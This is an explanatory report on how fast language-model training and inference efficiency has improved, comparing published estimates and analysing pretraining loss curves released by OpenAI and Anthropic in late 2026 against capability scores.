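Controlled experiments measure only the methods that researchers choose to test, mostly in small models. Released models reflect every change their developers made, including better data and company secrets, and some of these models are among the largest ever trained. Several studies therefore use the test results, release dates and training compute of released models to estimate how fast efficiency has grown. Their best-known result is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months.

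### Where the eight-month figure comes from

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT, started with results for more than 400 models on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. The results came from about 200 papers and the team's own tests of 25 models. About 230 models had the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text that the analysis needed. The main fit used at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper resemble each other and including more would make the result look more certain than it is.

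The team then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/(N × g^t)^α + B/(D × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year's methods make a parameter g times as effective as it was the year before, and a token h times as effective. Because C = 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of g × h a year even if nobody spends more. If g were 1.2 and h were 2.3, effective compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. The team left out the loss floor because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and they let A and B differ between the text collections.

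They compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and predicting the missing model's loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Versions in which α and β changed over time fitted almost as well, so the data do not rule out that the saving depends on scale.

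To convert a halving time of T months into a yearly factor, raise 2 to the power 12/T:

| Halving time | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold |
| 22 months | 1.5-fold |

The summary of the first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version keeps the eight-month estimate but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which Epoch AI attributes to updated data. Over two years, the older interval implies a gain of 3-fold to 28-fold, and the newer one 2-fold to 4,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the narrower range, putting the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year and citing a 2024 study.

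Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain. The team warned against taking that figure literally, because their dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They also estimated that compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years, and that this growth explains 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

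### Time and scale rise together

Newer models are usually also larger, so studies of released models have to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the best models use ten times as much compute and their loss falls by 0.3. The extra compute might explain the whole drop, with no improvement in methods. Or it might explain only 0.15 of the drop and better methods the other 0.15, which would make each year's improvement in methods worth another tenfold increase in compute. Data on the best models fit both explanations equally well.

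Only models away from the trend, such as small recent models or very large old ones, can answer the question, and nobody trained very large models in 2014. The team also had little data from before 2017. When they repeated the fit without Transformers, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval was wide enough to include efficiency getting worse.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a related problem with the formula, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some are ahead, and this may affect how much data or compute they choose to use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gains from their methods will be attributed to data, and the estimate of progress will be too low. If better methods instead let developers succeed with less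 data, the estimate will be too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the study. A true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill also found a hint that the published rate may be too high. The exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to released models. Because the estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting this would lengthen an eight-month halving time to six years, or efficiency growth of about 12% a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls this potentially a devastating rebuttal.

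The ninefold correction is probably too large. The preferred fit has no loss floor, and exponents in laws without a floor are much smaller than in laws with one. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the measured effect of time, so the ratio of that effect to the exponents may still be about right. The original team reports that including a floor barely changed the halving time. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

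Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of the objection by allowing developers to differ. They analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression explains each score by training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had about twice the odds of models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023), the same gain as using 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the progress shared across developers was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

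This is close to the older estimate, although the models, the test and the years are different. Efficiency differed greatly between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Even after accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company's methods can also improve from one model to the next, and it may adjust its compute in response, so the regression removes only some of the bias that Whitfill described.

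### A capability scale instead of loss

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of recent models, which owe much of their ability to training after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, uses the capability scale behind the ECI instead. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

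Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with one recipe, which separates k from b because only compute changed within each family. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability. For comparison, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65.

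The team then used this k to calculate b for every other model with known or estimated compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about 6-fold a year.

This approach partly separates the effects of time and scale, but it relies on only 12 models, all from one company. Estimated efficiency growth is 4-fold a year with k from Llama 2 and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. The second estimate is higher because its k implies that compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the same progress. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and gives an overall range of 1- to 50-fold a year.

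The estimate also depends on which models are included, because a company can set a capability record with ordinary methods and an enormous budget. When the team instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, the rate rose to 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's newsletter lists two other calculations from the same paper: an ordinary regression that gives 20-fold and a direct comparison of models with similar capability that gives 10-fold. The statistical calculations assume that k is the same at every scale, and the direct comparison has too little data to show whether the gain depends on scale.

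### Catching up at 16 to 60 times a year

A simpler method, which Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The slope is the rate of catch-up. Mertens and colleagues applied a version of this to a low score on MMLU-Pro that models had first reached by January 2023. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about 7-fold a year. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year.

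Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the method most fully in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one index. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. Scher drew a line for every fifth point on the index, showing how the compute needed to reach that score changed over time. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year. Averaging the lines on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on those Scher trusted more, gave 57-fold, the source of the "60" in the title.

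The line for a score of 20 shows the compute needed falling about 9-fold a year, while the line for 45 shows it falling 30,000-fold. Without the line for 45, Scher's weighted average would drop from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is the safer figure.

One critic objected that the high result was due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. A line that starts from such a model drops steeply once a more efficient company reaches the same score. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate, but training methods had not improved that much in a week.

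When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because small choices changed the results so much. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the headline suggests, since Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the critic's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall.

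Fast catch-up is therefore quite plausible, even if the exact rate is not. But these lines start only after somebody has reached a capability, so they don't show how quickly better methods improve the strongest models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters much more for those models. The top model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between their first and last periods, and compute's share in explaining the top score rose from 77% to 88%. The last top model was GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never disclosed, so the 5,000-fold figure is partly a guess.

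### The price of an answer

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running finished models instead of training them. For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens used on a benchmark by the price per token, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

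Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. To reduce the effect of competition, the team looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so companies offering them can't charge much more than the chips cost. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year on the two tests. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, with 90% intervals of about 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9.

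These figures cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Including all open-weight models eliminates the fall on the science questions (0.85-fold, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7) and reduces the fall on mathematics to 1.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. The rate also depends on how well the models score. Without the adjustments for competition and hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

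A threefold fall in the compute needed per answer can correspond to very different changes in training compute. If a developer always splits training compute optimally between parameters and tokens, a model with a third of the parameters is trained on about a third of the tokens, so it needs about a ninth of the training compute. If the developer overtrains the smaller model, training compute may not fall at all.

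### Different rates for different abilities

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses another measure, capability per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), it doubles about every 3.5 months on reasoning benchmarks, which is nearly 11-fold a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested whether factual knowledge follows the same trend, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so if knowledge followed the reasoning trend, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper attributes this to developers finding ways to fit more reasoning and language skill, but not more facts, into a given number of parameters.

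Other studies also found faster progress in mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. At a given level of compute, the scores that Zhang and colleagues studied kept rising in mathematics but not on most other tests. If the compute needed for every ability fell several-fold each year, scores should have risen on all the tests. A forecaster who applies one rate to everything will probably overestimate a future model's factual knowledge and perhaps underestimate its mathematical ability.

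### When estimates agree by accident

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes listed three apparently consistent estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: the eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year (a 6-month halving time), and the 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* (about 7.5 months). Byrnes argues that the agreement means little because the three figures measure different things.

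The eight-month figure refers to the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage as training runs got larger, in which case efficiency growth would slow if compute stopped growing. He attributes most of the fall in the price of using models to distillation from ever better large models.

Amodei's figure seems to include gains from software that gets more work out of each chip, and a forecaster can easily count these gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, and delays from connecting them lower the rate to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, which the company may call a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outsider who assumes 60% throughout has already included that gain in the estimate of training compute, and would count it again by multiplying compute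 by the company's efficiency figure.

Byrnes also points out that 4-fold a year for seven years would be 16,000-fold, which is hard to believe from changes to methods alone. This argument is weaker, because Amodei's 4-fold was a guess at the current rate, and he cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over those seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes considers this reading too generous to Amodei.

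Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small public model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, and together they reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

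The split is a guess, and Byrnes admits having no experience training language models. But Gundlach gets a similar result from the NanoGPT speedrun. Adding rough estimates for better data and better use of it raises the speedrun's annual gain from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold. Both figures are for models about the size of GPT-2, where scale-dependent gains would be small.

### Guessed compute, borrowed ability and targeted tests

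The training compute of many of the most important models is an outside estimate. Errors in these estimates do not cancel out in the lines-on-a-graph method, because it selects the model with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave efficiency growth of about 200-fold a year until Scher corrected the figures for a few such models. Even correct figures can mislead over short periods. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. That would be an annual rate of 5¹²-fold, or over 200 million-fold.

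Missing data also distorts the result. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate for it and left it out. Most compute figures exclude RL, so improvements from RL look entirely like gains in efficiency, even though they took extra compute.

Distillation causes a similar error, because researchers usually count the small model's compute but not the large one's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drops distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't reveal which of their models are distilled. Scher includes them, which is reasonable for estimating catch-up, since followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. It isn't reasonable for estimating progress at the frontier because, as Epoch AI explains, a company whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but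 not to get a better model from another 10²⁵ FLOP.

Benchmark scores can also rise faster than real ability, because developers train for the tests they expect to face. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to agentic tasks and tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Older models therefore look weaker on it than on the tests of their own time, which makes progress look faster. Epoch AI thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since some of the models' skill carries over to other work. Studies based on loss are less affected, but they miss most of the gains from post-training.

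### The published rates side by side

Epoch AI tried to take all of this into account in its best guess of 10-fold a year, which it published in February 2026 and had not updated by September. This estimate is higher than the loss-based ones mainly because it includes training after pretraining. One study that Epoch AI cites found that early reasoning models alone brought a gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But Ho also gives a reason to doubt such a high rate. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. A simpler comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, implies only 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on gpt-oss-20b doing much better on MMLU with the same training compute.

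The assumed rate of efficiency growth can determine a forecast's outcome. In GovAI's simulations, a software intelligence explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

In the table, a rate of 3 means the quantity needed falls to a third in a year. The rate for Mertens and colleagues is their total gain spread over the time between their two periods.

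| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%, first version); 1.5–64 (90%, conference version) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, progress shared by all developers | October 2022–March 2025 | About 3.5 | None given |
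| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The same, models with the best methods | Up to 2025 | 9 | 3–40 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Least training compute that matches an earlier capability | March 2023–September 2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, around Scher's overall estimate of 20) |
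| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open-weight models at a given score, adjusted for hardware | April 2024–October 2025 | 3.2–3.3 | 1.4–7.9 (90%, both tests) |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Training compute saved by core learning methods, without the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction | 2018–early 2026 | About 1.3 | None given |
| Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability, best guess | Early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

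## Loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all public evidence on how loss falls came from small experiments and open models, because the companies with the strongest models kept most of their figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a series of losses going back to 2022, and Anthropic followed on 4 December with a series going back to 2023. Many of these models also have capability scores, so forecasters can check how well loss predicts capability at the frontier.

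### OpenAI's losses on its own code

OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Private code suits this purpose because models trained on much of the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants of them, as Weights & Biases explains in a summary of OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5.

The first two values in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on both companies' charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. For reasoning models such as o1 and o3, the loss is that of the base model before RL.

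| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.904, a geometric mean over all tokens). At a loss of 0.761, the probability is about 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

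According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. This is a forecast by analogy with the abilities that appeared at 0.76. The mathematical results also depended on more than pretraining. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, credits years of research and large investments in both pretraining and RL. A loss of 0.76 may have been necessary for those results, but the loss figures can't show that it was sufficient.

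### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki's. 机器之心 lists the curve's values alongside the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version uses the same statistical method as the original but adds the company's internal tests to public ones.

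| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
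| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. The August internal model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, so a curve of released models lags behind Anthropic's progress.

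Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean Claude models predict text better. The two companies use different test texts and tokenizers, and the choice of unit alone could produce a gap this large. If a token has four characters on average, a loss of 0.9 nats per token equals 0.225 nats per character.

Percentage reductions in loss don't show which company's models improved more, because each company's test text has its own loss floor. Loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. If one company is much closer to the floor for its text, the same percentage represents a much larger improvement in the model. To compare the companies, someone would have to test both sets of base models on the same text and divide the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens.

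### A change of slope in early 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, analysed OpenAI's series two days after its publication. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

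The factor of seven is uncertain, partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). If loss had fallen by 0.032 per year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the factor would be about five, even with the same 2026 models.

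After Anthropic published its curve, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The table shows the same pattern. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, or about 0.043 a year. This doubling is partly due to comparing a released model with an unreleased one. Among released models alone, loss fell by only 0.013 after Mythos Preview, not much faster than before.

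A forecast of when OpenAI will reach Pachocki's next range depends heavily on the reason for the change. The table starts from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and applies three rates.

| Rate used | Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.057 | 13 months | 17 months |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |

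The first row is the right one if OpenAI has found a permanently faster way to improve. The second row is probably a better guide if 2026 was a year of catching up. The third row covers a period when OpenAI made little progress in pretraining, so it would apply only if that happened again.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, explains most of the change without any new source of progress. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and its supply of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 it solved its pretraining problems with a model code-named Spud. It could then use two years of saved-up research all at once, and train on spare compute that it had not been able to use before.

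Spud is apparently GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports a similar remark by him about GPT-5.5. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months. Outside estimates give three to four months for a company's largest training runs, so OpenAI had time for at least one more, larger run. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to 0.761 must have come after Spud. This suggests that the later, larger runs mattered more than Spud itself.

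Growth in compute and saved-up research affect a forecast differently because a company can apply two years of unused ideas only once, while compute can keep growing for as long as the company can pay for it. Neither OpenAI's chart nor gw's dates show how much each contributed. gw's account does explain the weaker break in Anthropic's curve. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, so the company probably had less catching up to do. METR likewise attributes part of the difference between the companies to OpenAI's flat period.

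AI systems may also have sped up the research. In September 2026, OpenAI said its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This doesn't mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast, because a day of machine work may be worth less than a day of a researcher's time, and experiments still have to wait for chips. The timing also counts against this explanation, because OpenAI gave the figure seven months after the break and must have started work on the first models after the break well before February, when its AI tools were weaker. Pachocki suggests that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, Lorica reports. AI help could therefore explain some of the progress between GPT-5.5 and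 GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fast rate would be most likely to last under this explanation. But there is little evidence that AI help started the acceleration.

Some of the change could be an artefact of how the text was tokenized, a concern that Don't Worry About the Vase mentions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average surprise per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks too high compared with GPT-4's, and the flat period hides some improvement. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026, however. Another new tokenizer could lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without a better model only if it cut the same code into 19% more tokens, and the previous change probably reduced the number of tokens.

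The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and has also criticised the use of code as the only test. Developers now train their models on more code, so newer models may have improved more on this test than on text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tested this concern by measuring the losses of open-weight base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly affected the relation between loss and capability. This makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to code, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

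OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. This matters less than it seems, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the losses together rather than make only the 2026 models look better.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists ways a developer could make a model's loss look worse without harming its performance after RL. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Kaplan worries that a hard limit on loss would make such choices attractive even to companies that don't set out to cheat. Even without a limit, ordinary changes of this kind between models would shift the loss slightly, and with so few models after February 2026, the slope is sensitive to each one.

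Shorter delays between training and release could also have made the slope steeper, but not by nearly enough to explain a sevenfold change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's internal models improve by a steady 0.06 a year. If the company cuts the delay from nine months to three over one year, its released models improve by 0.09 that year and by 0.06 a year afterwards. A real improvement in pretraining most likely explains most of the fall, and the sequence of events favours gw's account of how it happened.

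### Equal loss, unequal capability

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss. They come close to a natural experiment in which pretraining stays nearly constant while later training changes. The table gives their AECI scores from 机器之心 and, as a check, their scores on Epoch AI's public ECI.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
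| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public scores differ from Anthropic's by no more than about 2 points, and the four models' intervals do not overlap, so measurement error can't explain their order. Kaplan uses these figures to object to Pachocki's proposal that companies pace AI development with common limits on loss, since such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

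Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The three Sonnets from 3.5 to 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI rises from 130 to 140.5. The August 2026 internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243), but also a slightly lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4).

Kaplan attributes the gains at constant loss to large-scale RL. However, the o-series models also differ from GPT-4o in writing out long reasoning before they answer. overfeed.news reports Pachocki as saying that this reasoning does not reduce the loss, which OpenAI measures on the base model. The 22 points therefore combine the effects of RL and of extra computation when the model is used, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

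Forecasts of GPT-6.2 Astra's score from these pairs vary widely with the starting point. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning. Between them, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01 of loss. Extending that line from GPT-4.5 to a loss of 0.761 gives 178, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's actual score of 176.4. But GPT-6.2 Astra is a reasoning model, so o3 is a better starting point because its score already includes gains from RL. The same slope then gives 199, which is 23 points too high. The first forecast is close only because leaving out RL offsets an overestimate of how much lower loss adds to the score.

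Loss is still informative when later training is similar or improves steadily. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss almost always goes with a higher AECI. To measure how much progress happens outside pretraining, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from each model's release date and its base model's loss. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released from January 2025 to July 2026. Release date and loss together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At constant loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The strongest open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss.

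A forecast based on loss therefore needs a second term for everything that happens after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that this term is about as large as the first in open-weight models, but the ratio may be different for OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio also can't be constant over time, because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025, when almost all the company's progress came from work after pretraining.

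### Why the capability indexes did not break trend

If loss is a good measure of a base model's strength, a sevenfold acceleration should be visible in capability scores. METR found no matching acceleration in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. On Epoch AI's public scale, OpenAI's best model gained about 12 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and another 11 points in the nine months from then to GPT-6 Astra. The second rate is slightly higher than the first, but far less than seven times as high.

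Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or check an answer. A model can get better at this while its loss stays the same. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the ECI and the MCI, so better token use and lower loss both raise the scores. If OpenAI advanced mainly through better token use in 2024 and 2025, and mainly through lower loss in 2026, overall progress could have been steady throughout. METR publishes such notes with less review than its research reports, and the researchers present this only as a hypothesis.

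The earlier history supports the idea that progress came from two separate sources. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the ECI of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced its first reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time, and when its loss improved faster, its capability scores did not accelerate. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which many people attribute to AI coding agents. nostalgebraist suspects that the cause was again large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

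According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This fits the idea that lower loss improves what a model can do without written reasoning, while RL improves what it can do with long written reasoning.

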